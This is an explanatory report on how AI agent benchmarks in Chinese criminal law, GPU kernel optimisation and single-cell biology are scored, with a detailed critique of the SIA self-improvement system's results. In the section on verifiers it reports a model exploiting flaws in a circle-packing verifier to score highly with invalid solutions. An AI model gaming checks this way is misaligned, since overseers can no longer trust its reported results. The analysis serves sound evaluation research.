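# AI agent benchmarks in law, GPU kernel optimisation and biology: what they measure and how far gains on them transfer

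## Background: how an agent is scored, and what "general improvement" could mean

An AI agent is a language model together with the code that lets it use tools and act over several steps. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Several research groups have built systems that improve agents automatically by running an agent, examining its mistakes, changing something and running it again. The groups usually demonstrate these systems on a few benchmarks from unrelated fields. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses criminal law, a program for graphics processors and gene data from single cells. Whether such results amount to general improvement depends on what the system improved and where its developers measured the gain.

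### One agent and 100 case files

Suppose a developer has built an agent that reads a criminal case file and names the charge, and has 100 old files with the correct charge known for each. The agent contains a language model with billions of learned numbers, called weights, which stay the same unless someone trains the model further. The code around the model is called the harness. It consists of the prompt, the tool for looking up past cases, the memory, the retries after an error, and the lines that pick the charge out of the model's reply. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, define an agent as a model and its harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent therefore always tests the two together.

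The harness can account for much of the score. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked one unchanged model to identify the charge in Chinese criminal cases. The model was right 7% of the time when it saw only the case, 29% when the harness supplied as many solved examples as it could, and 45% with a harness that their automatic search found.

The verifier is the program or rubric that turns an agent's output into a score. Here it compares the agent's charge with the correct one and counts the matches. Suppose the developer sets aside 40 of the files as a held-out test set, which plays no part in improving the agent or in choosing between versions of it. The other 60 are the search set, whose scores guide the changes. The first version gets 27 of the 60 search files and 18 of the 40 test files right, which is 45% on both. The best later version gets 42 search files right (70%)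 but only 24 test files (60%). The gain is 25 points on the search set and 15 points on the test set. Only the 15-point gain is a fair guide to improvement on new files, and even that is rough because it rests on six more correct files.

Gains shrink in this way partly because a harness picks up rules that fit particular files, and partly because choosing the highest-scoring of many versions favours lucky ones. Lee and colleagues generated 40 candidate harnesses for their classification tasks. The best reached 56.7% accuracy on the search set, while the harness they selected averaged 48.6% on the held-out test sets, though some of the gap may come from harder test cases. On TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, they used the same tasks for the search and the reported results, arguing that the benchmark was too small and too expensive to split. They did check the harness for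 text copied from individual tasks. Their result is good evidence that the search can find a strong harness for those 89 tasks, but much weaker evidence that the harness would do well on other tasks.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking the goal it stood for once people optimise it. For example, if most files from one court concern theft, a harness that guesses "theft" whenever that court's name appears will score better without getting any better at legal reasoning. A held-out set drawn from the same files does not expose this shortcut, because it works there too.

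### Reading a score

A rise from 45% to 70% is a gain of 25 points, or a relative gain of 56%. Relative gains look larger when the baseline, the result with which the new one is compared, is low. For example, going from 5% to 10% doubles the score but adds only five points. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures. In the SIA abstract, "25.1%" on the legal benchmark is a difference in points, while "20.4%" on the biological one is a relative gain.

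Scores also depend on the number of attempts, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If the agent tries one case file ten times and gets it right twice, pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to draw three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

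The choice of k can change which system looks better. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model in an optimised harness with a larger model in a plain one, on 100 of the Chinese criminal cases. With one attempt per case, the small model led by 16 points, but the lead was gone by the eleventh attempt. With 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60 cases, the small model solved 56, and the small model in its original harness solved 53. Optimising the harness mostly made the small model more reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally, and added few that it could not solve before.

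Which score matters depends on how the agent will be used. A high pass@64 is valuable when there is a way to identify the good attempt, such as timing programs to find a fast one. A lawyer with 64 suggested charges and no answer key gains very little from it and would care more about consistency. For such cases, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that is right 75% of the time gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time.

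Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. An overly literal verifier can reduce it. On a question-answering benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that a verifier demanding an exact match rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the reference answer was just "Marcy Playground". A model with 32 billion weights scored below an 8-billion-weight model from the same family under that verifier, but above it under a more lenient one. Weak validity is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

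### Solution, agent or method

The word "improvement" covers three different objects: a solution, an agent, and a method for improving agents.

A solution is a finished product, such as a program that does a fixed calculation faster. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) built a system to find "one great solution rather than many good ones on average". It trains a model on its own attempts at a single problem, 512 in each of 50 rounds, and keeps the best of the 25,600. On a calculation used in predicting protein structures, its best program took 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, against 1,371 for the fastest human entry in a public competition. To verify such a claim, someone only has to check that the program gives correct results, time it again, and compare it with the best existing one. The claim doesn't depend on how often the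 model failed along the way or whether the trained model can do anything else.

To count as improved, an agent with one set of weights and one harness must do better across many cases or tasks than its earlier version did. Testing this means comparing the old and new versions on held-out cases, with the same verifier and the same number of attempts. The agent must also stay frozen during the test. Some systems, as Zhou and colleagues point out, keep changing the agent during use, so the final score comes from a succession of agents. To show that one agent has improved in both law and programming, researchers must test the same frozen agent on both.

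A method for improving agents is harder to test, because its product is another agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the task agent, which does the work, from the meta agent, which rewrites it. A meta agent produces up to k new task agents, and the one that does best on validation cases is selected. The paper's measure, imp@k, is how far that agent beats the starting agent on test cases. The researchers first developed meta agents on two jobs, predicting which papers a conference would accept and writing the reward rules for training a simulated robot. They then froze the meta agents and used them to improve an agent that grades olympiad mathematics, a job not used in their development. The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of zero on this job, while the developed ones produced substantial gains. Testing on a new job is the right way to support a claim about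 a method, but this result covers only one new domain. The starting agent also scored zero on the grading task because it did not produce answers in the required format, so some of the gain may come merely from learning that format.

A claim about a method also needs a comparison with the same number of attempts, since almost any procedure finds something good in 25,600 tries. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the same model as many attempts without the training, and it got no lower than 5,390 microseconds. They also reported every problem they tried, including those on which they set no record.

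Success in three domains can support the claim that a method works across domains without testing whether a single agent does. SIA tunes a separate agent for each of its three tasks, so its results are evidence about the method and don't show whether one agent could do well on all three.

### Five steps of transfer

A targeted gain is a rise in score that comes from optimising for the benchmark in question. Transfer is the part of that gain that remains when something changes, and the change can be small or large:

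1. New cases of the same task: case files that the agent has not seen, with the same list of charges.
2. New settings: the same task with longer inputs, a different dataset or, for a program, a different processor.
3. New tasks in the domain: drafting a legal memo, say, for an agent tuned to name charges.
4. New domains: programming or biology, for an agent tuned on law.
5. Real work: an office or a laboratory, where nobody has tidied the inputs and no verifier stands ready.

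Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, built a similar ladder out of text-based games, without the last step. They call a gain self-improvement to the extent that it persists on unseen material, and task fitting to the extent that it is limited to the training cases. They tried three improvement methods on six games. Of the 18 combinations, 16 improved results on new cases of the same game, 14 on harder versions, and 9 on a different game that required the same main ability. They tested only one method on transfer to games that required a different ability, and 5 of 8 transfers helped. These counts don't reflect the size of the changes, some of which were tiny, and games are very different from professional work. Between one pair of games, all three methods produced a gain when transferred in one direction and a loss in the other. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a related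 pattern in AI research tasks. Experience from the same task helped more often than it hurt for every model, while experience from other tasks helped more often than it hurt for five models and hurt more often than it helped for two.

Gains carry over to some new settings but not others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their programs only on the H100 during the search, yet the winner also beat the best human entry on three other processors, and on the older A100 it took less than half the time. Text-classification harnesses have a more mixed record. Lee and colleagues found one that beat a strong hand-designed rival by 7.7 points on the datasets used in the search and by 2.9 points on nine new ones. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on three new datasets, and it fell behind the plain harness on all three once each system had 64 attempts. One reason, visible in the code, was that the harness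 allowed several labels per answer, separated by semicolons. This suits criminal cases with more than one charge, but the harness applied the same rule to bank customers' queries, where only one label can be right.

### Why law, kernels and biology

In all three domains, a computer can score thousands of attempts without an expert. In law, it can check an agent's answers against the labels that come with the case files. A GPU kernel, a small program that runs one calculation on a graphics processor, can be scored on how fast it runs. Single-cell data records the gene activity of individual cells but has many gaps, and a program can measure how close a cleaned-up version comes to reference data. Agents' results can also be compared with published ones, which is the reason Hebbar and colleagues give for using these benchmarks.

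A system like SIA needs a verifier before it can start, so its test domains all come from the part of professional work that a machine can score. This limits what testing on law, kernels and biology can prove about general improvement, even though the subjects seem far apart.

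## One system tested in all three domains: the SIA experiment

Hexo Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, released SIA (Self Improving AI) in May 2026. Most earlier systems changed either an agent's harness, as Lee and colleagues did, or its weights, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did. With SIA, Hebbar and colleagues changed both in one loop and asked whether this works better than changing the harness alone across contrasting domains.

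### How the loop works

A run starts with a description of the task, a verifier and sometimes some example code. From these a meta-agent, which runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a first harness. The harness goes around gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights that anyone can download and train. Together they form the task agent. Each round then has three steps:

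1. The task agent works through the dataset in a sandbox, where it can read the data but not alter them. The system logs every prompt, reply, tool call and extracted answer.
2. A feedback agent, which also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, goes through the harness code, the full log and the scores to find out why attempts failed.
3. The feedback agent either writes a new harness and leaves the weights alone, or trains the weights and leaves the harness alone.

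A harness update has the form

A(g+1) = F(A(g), τ(g), E(g), U)

where A(g) is the harness in round g, τ(g) is the log, E(g) is the scores and error messages, U is the task description and F is the feedback agent. The log matters because a score alone gives no clue to the cause of a failure. An agent that gets 13% may be misjudging the cases, or its code may be failing to find the answers in the model's replies.

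Training all 120 billion weights would be expensive, so SIA trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of the model's weights, W, giving W + BA. Only B and A change during training. In SIA, the thin side of each has 32 entries, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 table W, SIA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The model is trained with reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The feedback agent picks the exact method. One method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same case and gives each a weight of (r − m)/s, where r is the attempt's score and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If two of eight attempts name the right charge, those two each get +1.73 and the others each get −0.58. If all eight fail, their scores are equal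 and the model learns nothing from that case.

That is a problem for GPU kernels, since most of the programs a model writes at first either don't compile or run slowly. For this task the feedback agent chose a variant that weights attempts in proportion to exp(r/β), where a small β favours the best attempts. With β at 0.3 and four programs scoring 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.2, the last gets 94% of the weight.

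On all three tasks the feedback agent began with harness changes and turned to training once those stopped helping.

### The results

The legal task comes from LawBench, a set of Chinese legal benchmarks, and asks for one of 191 criminal charges. The kernel task is TriMul, the calculation from protein structure prediction that Yuksekgonul and colleagues also sped up. The biological task is to fill gaps in gene data from pancreas cells. Hebbar and colleagues report four scores for each:

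| Task and measure | First harness | Previous best | Harness changes only | Harness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench: share of charges named correctly | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul: 1,500 divided by runtime in microseconds | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Denoising: closeness to reference data, where 1 is perfect | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Combining harness changes with training gave the best result on every task, but how much each contributed varied widely. On law, harness changes brought 36.5 of the 56.6 points gained. On denoising, they brought about four fifths of the rise, though with them alone SIA only matched the previous best. On TriMul, they made the kernel just 1.14 times faster, and training then made it another 12 times faster.

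Hebbar and colleagues conclude that harness changes affect how an agent searches, while training builds domain intuition "that no prompt or scaffold can instil" (a scaffold is a harness). Their results fit this division poorly. On law, the feedback agent put domain knowledge into the harness by rebuilding it around a conventional text classifier, a statistical program that learns from labelled files which strings of characters go with which charge. On denoising, the model's first version after training added two lines of code that turn negative values into zero and round the rest to whole numbers. Hebbar and colleagues credit this step with the rise from 0.241 to 0.289. But an engineer could have put the same two lines into the harness, so the result shows only that the harness search missed them.

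The TriMul result is better evidence for training, because changes to the harness alone never got the kernel below 12,483 microseconds. Hebbar and colleagues also gave the tasks to two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the results are also evidence for training. Claude Code produced a kernel 1.50 times faster than the starting one, which beats SIA's harness-only result, and Codex scored 0.232 on denoising, close to SIA's 0.241. Before any training, SIA had a large lead only on law, where the coding agents scored 19.3% and 17.3%. Even that lead is weak evidence for SIA's design if the coding agents had fewer scored attempts to learn from.

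### Where the headline percentages come from

The abstract of the paper's second version gives gains of 25.1%, 12.4% and 20.4%. Another version of the abstract, which hexo-ai's *SIA (Self-Improving AI)*, the project's code repository, also uses, gives 56.6%, 91.9% and 502%. All six figures describe the same three final scores:

| Headline | Calculation | Compared with | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
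| Law, 25.1% | 70.1 − 45.0 | Previous best | Points |
| TriMul, 12.4% | (1,161 − 1,017) / 1,161 | Previous best | Cut in runtime |
| Denoising, 20.4% | (0.289 − 0.240) / 0.240 | Previous best | Relative gain |
| Law, 56.6% | 70.1 − 13.5 | First harness | Points |
| TriMul, 91.9% | (12,483 − 1,017) / 12,483 | Harness changes only | Cut in runtime |
| Denoising, 502% | (0.289 − 0.048) / 0.048 | First harness | Relative gain |

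The three numbers in each set can't be compared with one another. Expressed the same way as the denoising result, the law result would be a gain of 56% over the previous best, or 419% over the first harness. The 56% relative gain over the previous best is easy to confuse with the 56.6-point gain over the first harness, but the two numbers are close only by coincidence.

The abstract also presents all three gains in the second set as gains "over the initial baseline", but the 91.9% is measured from the best harness-only kernel. Measured from the first kernel, which took about 14,260 microseconds, the cut is 92.9%. The difference is tiny here, but later papers can misreport the baseline. SIA's kernel is 14.02 times faster than the first one, 12.3 times faster than the harness-only one and 1.14 times faster than the previous best. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later paper on agent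 harnesses, incorrectly lists the 14.02 as a speedup over harness-only. The repository also gives the previous best on denoising as 0.220 instead of 0.240, which would raise the 20.4% gain to 31%.

Comparisons with the previous best are more useful than comparisons with the first harness, provided that each previous best came from comparable conditions. The meta-agent wrote a minimal first harness before seeing any results, so a large gain over it partly reflects how little that harness could do.

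### Three separately tuned agents

SIA's three agents shared the base model, the feedback agent and the general training set-up, but each had its own harness and adapter. Hebbar and colleagues report no case in which an agent tuned on one task attempted another. Such a test would often make no sense for the harnesses, because one built to classify Chinese criminal charges is no use for writing GPU kernels. It would make sense for an adapter, which changes the model itself, because the model can still attempt any task. One could run the model with the legal adapter in a plain harness and ask it other legal questions, or check whether it had become worse at programming. One training method available to the feedback agent penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Hebbar and colleagues recommend this method where training might damage existing abilities, but none of the three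 reported tasks used it.

SIA has one safeguard against narrow tuning. The meta-agent sees descriptions of various tasks when it writes the first harness. In the instructions for an early release of the software, Hebbar and colleagues call these descriptions optional and say they help the agent generalise, "if that is your intention". But the descriptions mostly affect the first harness, and every later round optimises for the score on a single task.

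Of the three tasks, only LawBench has enough separate cases, 5,332 for training and 913 for testing, to show that an agent does better on new ones. TriMul has one fixed input size and denoising has one pancreas dataset, and neither task splits its material into search and test sets. On those two tasks, SIA produced solutions to specific problems, a fast kernel and a good recipe for cleaning the pancreas dataset.

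### Did the law test set stay held out?

Hebbar and colleagues describe the 913 files as held out. But they name a "held-out test-split grader" as the verifier for law, and they write that the harness updates ran against the same verifier that produced the reported scores. They also describe the law scripts as running against the test split. If so, the test files helped guide the search, which makes them a search set by the usual definition.

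The software works the same way. In the documentation for a later release, Hebbar and colleagues explain that the program scores the agent after every round against the answers in a private folder, then adds the scores to the feedback agent's next prompt. They call this "the signal the self-improvement loop optimizes against". The task agent never sees the answers, so it cannot simply copy them, but the test set is still not independent because the feedback agent can keep whatever raises the score on those files.

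How much this inflates the 70.1% depends on what the scores were used for. If they were used only to choose the best harness, luck in that choice can't explain a rise of 36.5 points. With 913 files, chance moves a score near 50% by about 1.7 points in either direction (one standard error), so the best of ten equally good harnesses would look about 2.5 points better than it is, or less if the ten make similar mistakes. Training is a bigger concern. If the rewards came from the 913 files, the model had repeated chances to learn the right charge for each one, and some of the last 20.1 points could come from memorisation. If they came from the 5,332 training files, the problem mostly disappears. Hebbar and colleagues state that harness search and training both optimise against the same fixed verifier, which suggests the rewards came from the 913 files. Scoring the final system once on new case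 files would show how much the 70.1% is inflated.

Repeated runs would help as well. Hebbar and colleagues report a single run for each score and no measure of variation between runs. Reinforcement learning and an automatic search through harnesses can both give different results when repeated, and scoring one run on 913 test files does not measure that variation.

### The missing comparison

Separating the effects of the harness and the weights would require testing both the first harness and the improved one with the original weights and with trained weights. SIA's table has no result for trained weights in the first harness. The table therefore shows that training improves results after the harness has stopped improving, but not that the harness work was needed. The combined system also had extra rounds of optimisation that the harness-only version didn't get.

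For TriMul, the previous best partly fills the gap, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues achieved it through training alone. SIA borrows their training objective and much of their software. The combined system's program ran 144 microseconds faster than theirs. This is a real gain on a heavily optimised program, but it suggests that combining the two methods adds far less than the 14-fold speedup implies. Some of the gain could also come from differences in the number of attempts.

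Later systems have made the comparison more carefully. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains one model to solve tasks and another to edit the harness. The combination scored 97.0%, against 89.5% for training the weights alone and 80.5% for changing the harness alone. This supports the idea behind SIA, though the paper warns that alternating between the two kinds of update does not guarantee that the model and harness will suit each other. *WHALE* (2026) alternates between training and harness search on three kinds of tool-using task. It uses separate data for each, and gives every version it compares the same starting point and a matched budget of updates. SIA's harness-only results would be a much stronger baseline if it had done the same.

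### Two optimisers and one verifier

Hebbar and colleagues discuss a limitation that is a version of Goodhart's law with two optimisers. The harness search looks for code that scores well with the current weights, and training then adjusts the weights to score well inside that harness. Both use only the verifier's score to measure progress towards the goal, so the process can settle on a harness and weights that score well together but do badly when someone changes the harness, the model or the cases. They offer this as a theoretical concern and report no experiment on it. One simple check would be to make small changes to each final harness, such as rewording the prompt, and see how far the score falls. Hebbar and colleagues asked readers which benchmark could separate the two kinds of improvement "without Goodharting the verifier" when they posted the paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing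 models and research.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a fixed verifier can mislead such a system. A small model wrote programs to pack circles into a square, and the initial verifier did not check whether the circles overlapped or crossed the square's edge. The model exploited this gap with a solution that scored 35.46 on the faulty verifier and 0 on a correct one. The system, which can edit its own verifier, added the missing checks. The model then exploited the new verifier's tolerance for very small overlaps, and its solution again had a true score of 0. After a second repair, it reached a valid score of 2.636, equal to the best result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.

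The system could detect these faults only because it regularly compared its own verifier with a correct one that it could not edit. SIA's loop has no such outside check. How much that matters varies by task. Luo and colleagues regard exact label matching, which LawBench uses, as reliable enough to leave unchanged, so for law the reuse of test files is the greater risk. Scoring by a kernel timing program or by distance from reference data makes it easier to score highly without achieving the intended result.

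### Which tasks the authors reported

Hebbar and colleagues chose benchmarks that allowed comparison with earlier systems. That makes sense for ranking methods, but it is a weaker basis for claiming general improvement, because nobody picked the tasks to represent the range of work that agents might do.

Hebbar and colleagues also ran SIA on a wider set of tasks, where the feedback agent chose training methods not used in the three reported experiments. They leave a fuller account to a future version. Without those results, readers cannot tell whether SIA usually succeeds as it did in all three experiments. The early software release came with charts of gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and hexo-ai reports first place on the hard part of MLE-Bench, OpenAI's collection of machine-learning competitions.

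The broadest public claims about SIA rest on MLE-Bench, not on the three domains in the paper. Hexo Labs said in its press release that SIA speeds up the path to superintelligence "by 350X as indicated by a benchmark designed by OpenAI", and named science, business and engineering as areas of use. The release doesn't explain what quantity grew 350-fold or from what baseline. According to *Superintelligence Must Be Open Source*, a trade press article, the figure came from Hexo's own tests at a time when the public MLE-Bench leaderboard was offline. TFiR's *How Self-Improving AI Works Without Human Intervention*, an interview with Hexo's chief executive, presents SIA as a "general-purpose self-improving agent", a description that fits the loop but not the specialised agents it produces.

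Outsiders can rerun part of the experiment. The repository includes four ready-made tasks, including LawBench but not TriMul or denoising. Its instructions cover harness rewriting, and the default task model is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights users cannot download and train. To reproduce the last column of the table, outsiders would have to supply the other two tasks and the training stage. They would also have to choose between two versions of the paper, because one names GRPO as the training method for law and the other names PPO, a related method that trains a second network to predict scores. No one seems to have published a rerun of the full table. Later papers such as *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cite SIA mainly for its design, which combines harness edits with weight updates.

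## Law: from naming the criminal charge to drafting legal work

SIA scored 70.1% on a narrow task in Chinese criminal law, in which an agent reads a description of what a defendant did and names the charge. The significance of a high score depends on where the descriptions and answers come from and how many solved cases the agent can learn from.

### Naming the charge

The cases come from CAIL2018, a dataset for a Chinese competition in predicting court judgments. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, began with 5.7 million criminal documents that China's Supreme People's Court had published online. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and dropped charges with fewer than 30 cases, which left 2.68 million cases and 202 charges. The input is the part of each judgment that describes the facts. The answers are the charge, the law articles and the prison term, which they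 extracted from the court's decision using text patterns. According to COHUBICOL's profile of the dataset, *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, it is not known whether anyone checked the cases where these patterns gave contradictory answers.

Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) sampled 500 CAIL2018 cases for LawBench, their benchmark for testing language models on Chinese law. In their example, a car owner named Ren fakes traffic accidents to make an insurance company pay for the damage, and the correct answer is "insurance fraud".

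The facts in this example come from the indictment, so the prosecutors had already chosen a charge and described the events in a way that supported it. Words such as "fabricated" and "deceive", next to the name of an insurance company, almost reveal the charge. Fei and colleagues say the task also supplies the number of the law article that the court applied, although their sample prompt contains only the facts. An article number would make the task much easier, since many articles cover only one or two charges, but the agent in SIA gets only the facts.

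A lawyer defending Ren would have to find out what happened, decide which evidence to challenge, research the law, argue in court, advise him and draft documents. The charge task involves none of this. Xiao and colleagues also removed cases with several defendants because they are much harder to predict. The task covers only Chinese criminal law. Chinese judges base their decisions mainly on statutes, while lawyers in England or the United States also have to work with precedents.

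Of LawBench's 20 tasks, two test recall of legal knowledge, ten test understanding of legal texts, and eight, including charge prediction, test the use of legal knowledge. Other tasks include correcting errors in legal documents, calculating the sum of money involved in a crime and answering questions from the public. GPT-4, the best of the 51 models tested in 2023, scored 42.0 on predicting charges, 82.6 on predicting prison terms and 15.4 on reciting law articles. These scores use different measures, so they don't rank the tasks by difficulty, but they do show that performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on the rest. SIA's 70.1% is for charge prediction alone, and Hebbar and colleagues report no scores for the other 19 tasks.

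The original measure differs from SIA's too. Since a defendant can face several charges, Fei and colleagues used F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's charges that are correct) with recall (the share of correct charges that the agent named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the only correct charge is fraud and the agent answers "theft; fraud", precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 67%. SIA's measure, top-1 accuracy, counts only the agent's first choice, so the same answer scores zero if theft is that choice. This difference alone means that SIA's 70.1% can't be compared with GPT-4's 42.0.

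### Two tests behind 45.0% and 70.1%

The previous best result in SIA's table, 45.0%, comes from Lee and colleagues. They used the same base model as Hebbar and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, but the two groups' tests were otherwise very different. Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) repeated the search by Lee and colleagues and give the sizes of the data splits in *Task-CoEvolve*.

| | Lee and colleagues | Hebbar and colleagues |
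|---|---|---|
| Score | 45.0% | 70.1% |
| Possible answers | 215 | 191 |
| Solved cases to learn from | 200 | 5,332 |
| Test cases | 100 | 913 |
| Model weights | Unchanged | Trained |
| Harness optimised for | Law, medicine and chemistry together | Law alone |
| Test scores during the search | Hidden | Apparently visible |

The number of solved cases is probably the most important difference. With 200 cases and 215 possible answers, at least 15 answers have no example, and most others can have only one or two. SIA had an average of 28 examples per charge. Telling embezzlement from ordinary theft is far easier with 28 examples of each than with one.

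CAIL2018 has only 202 charges, so the 215 possible answers probably include combinations, such as theft together with fraud. Kim and colleagues, who used the same task, describe it as predicting a set of charges. If an agent has to name the whole set, it can identify the main charge and still get the case wrong, whereas SIA's agent only has to name one charge.

SIA's data also cannot be the original LawBench sample. Hebbar and colleagues attribute all 6,245 of their cases to LawBench, but Fei and colleagues sampled only 500 for the charge task. Most of SIA's cases must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps the full CAIL2018 dataset. The two teams almost certainly used different test cases under the same benchmark name.

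Chance matters less than these differences. If an agent is right on a share p of n test cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is 9.8 points either way for 45.0% on 100 cases, and 3.0 points for 70.1% on 913 cases. The difference between the two scores has a margin of about 10 points, so if everything else were equal, SIA's lead would be between 15 and 35 points. Luck in drawing the test cases cannot explain a lead that large, though it can easily explain the five-point gap between SIA's harness-only score of 50.0% and the 45.0%.

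The search is a second source of chance. Miyai and colleagues ran the full search three times and got an average of 40.3% on law, with a spread of 3.8 points either way. Their set-up was slightly different, with 60 candidate harnesses instead of 40 and different starting harnesses. The average over all three datasets was 48.6%, the same as in the original. The original 45.0% on law therefore looks somewhat lucky, but the search seems to work about as well as Lee and colleagues said.

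The spread of 3.8 points covers only the variation between searches, because all three runs used the same 100 test cases. Using so few test cases adds further uncertainty. Searches can vary even more when they score each candidate harness on fewer cases. In one variant that Miyai and colleagues tried, which scored each harness on three randomly chosen law cases per round, the spread on law was 9.9 points.

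Replacing 45.0% with 40.3% would increase SIA's lead to 29.8 points, so Hebbar and colleagues did not choose a weak figure to beat. But the lead combines the effects of 27 times as many solved cases, weight training, a law-specific harness and perhaps an easier answer format. To separate the effect of the method, someone could run SIA with 200 solved cases and score it on the 100 test cases that Lee and colleagues used. Running Lee and colleagues' search on SIA's 5,332 cases would work just as well.

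### What an ordinary classifier can do

SIA's improved harness centres on a conventional text classifier, TF-IDF with a linear support vector machine, which is decades older than language models.

TF-IDF weights each string in a case file by multiplying the number of times it occurs there by log(N/d), where N is the number of files and d is the number of files that contain the string. With SIA's 5,332 files, a string found in 4,000 of them gets a factor of 0.29, while one found in only 20 gets 5.6. Rare and informative strings, such as the words for a forged invoice, therefore count for much more than common ones, such as the word for defendant. The linear classifier, which like TF-IDF represents no legal rules, then learns a set of numbers for each charge. It multiplies these by the weights in a new file, adds up the results and picks the charge with the highest total.

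Xiao and colleagues tested this technique and two others on CAIL2018, using 1.71 million cases for training and 965,000 for testing:

| Classifier | Accuracy on charges | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with a linear classifier | 94.0% | 56.2% |
| FastText, a simple method based on word sequences | 94.3% | 39.7% |
| Convolutional neural network | 97.6% | 21.4% |

Macro-recall is calculated by finding the share of cases a classifier gets right for each charge, then averaging those shares, so a rare charge counts as much as a common one. Accuracy and macro-recall differ so much because the ten most common charges cover 79% of the cases, while the ten rarest cover 0.12%. A classifier that was perfect on the ten most common charges and always wrong on the other 192 would have an accuracy of 79% and a macro-recall of 5%. The neural network has the best accuracy in the table and the worst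 macro-recall.

The competition produced better results. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers waited until every team had finalised its model, then collected 35,922 new judgments for the test. On these, the best entry reached an F1 of 0.962 with all cases pooled and 0.836 with every charge counting equally. The teams mostly used neural networks of the time, often combining several, and techniques such as showing the model more examples of rare charges. This test was stricter than SIA's because the test cases were not in the dataset while the teams developed their models.

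SIA's 70.1% is still not directly comparable with the result of a simple 2018 classifier that scored 24 points higher. The older classifiers were trained on about 320 times as many cases, and their test cases had the natural mix of charges, in which a few common crimes dominate. Hebbar and colleagues do not give the mix in their 913 cases. If rarer charges make up a larger share of those cases, macro-recall is the fairer comparison. On that measure, the 50.0% from SIA's classifier-based harness is close to the 56.2% that the same technique reached with far more data.

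The older results show that the "previous best" of 45.0% was the best for a language model with unchanged weights and 200 solved cases, not the best anyone had achieved at predicting Chinese criminal charges. A more useful baseline for SIA would be a standard classifier trained by a competent engineer on the same 5,332 cases and tested on the same 913. SIA's harness-only score may be close to that baseline, since the feedback agent spent several rounds tuning such a classifier. A modern neural classifier trained on the same cases might do better, and without that result nobody can say how much of the final 20.1 points required an agent.

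It is also uncertain how far those last 20.1 points reflect legal understanding rather than coding skill. According to Hebbar and colleagues, each of the model's attempts during training was a program for classifying the cases. Training therefore rewarded programs that got more charges right, and it improved the model's ability to write classification code. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the gain to a better understanding of similar charges, such as different kinds of theft and fraud. Both explanations could be true if the model wrote its knowledge of the charges into its programs. But a model can also raise its score by writing better machine-learning code, without understanding the law any better.

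A simple experiment would help to settle this question of construct validity. The trained and untrained models would each read new cases and name the charge, using a plain harness with no classifier. If the trained model did much better, the training would have improved its legal judgement. If the two did equally well, the benchmark would have measured programming with legal data.

### From short questions to whole matters

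Earlier attempts to test legal ability more broadly mostly added short tasks. LegalBench (2023) has 162 tasks based on American law, and Fei and colleagues describe it as the first step towards a collaborative benchmark of legal reasoning. Its breadth makes it harder to score well with a single trick, as a classifier might on charge prediction. But *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) groups it with LawBench as a benchmark of bounded tasks. An agent that can answer 162 kinds of short question may still be unable to read a folder of contracts and write a sound memo about them.

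Longer answers are difficult to score automatically. LawBench includes a task in which a member of the public asks a legal question and the model writes a reply. Fei and colleagues scored the replies with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference answer is:

"The court will probably reject the claim because the limitation period has expired."

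The reply "The claim is almost certainly time-barred" gives the same advice as the reference but shares only two words in order with it, so its Rouge-L score is 0.21 out of 1. The score rises to 0.89 for "The court will probably accept the claim because the limitation period has not expired", which is the opposite advice. GPT-4's score of 19.65 out of 100 on this task could therefore reflect poor advice or just different wording. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that Rouge-L cannot fully reflect how people would judge the answers.

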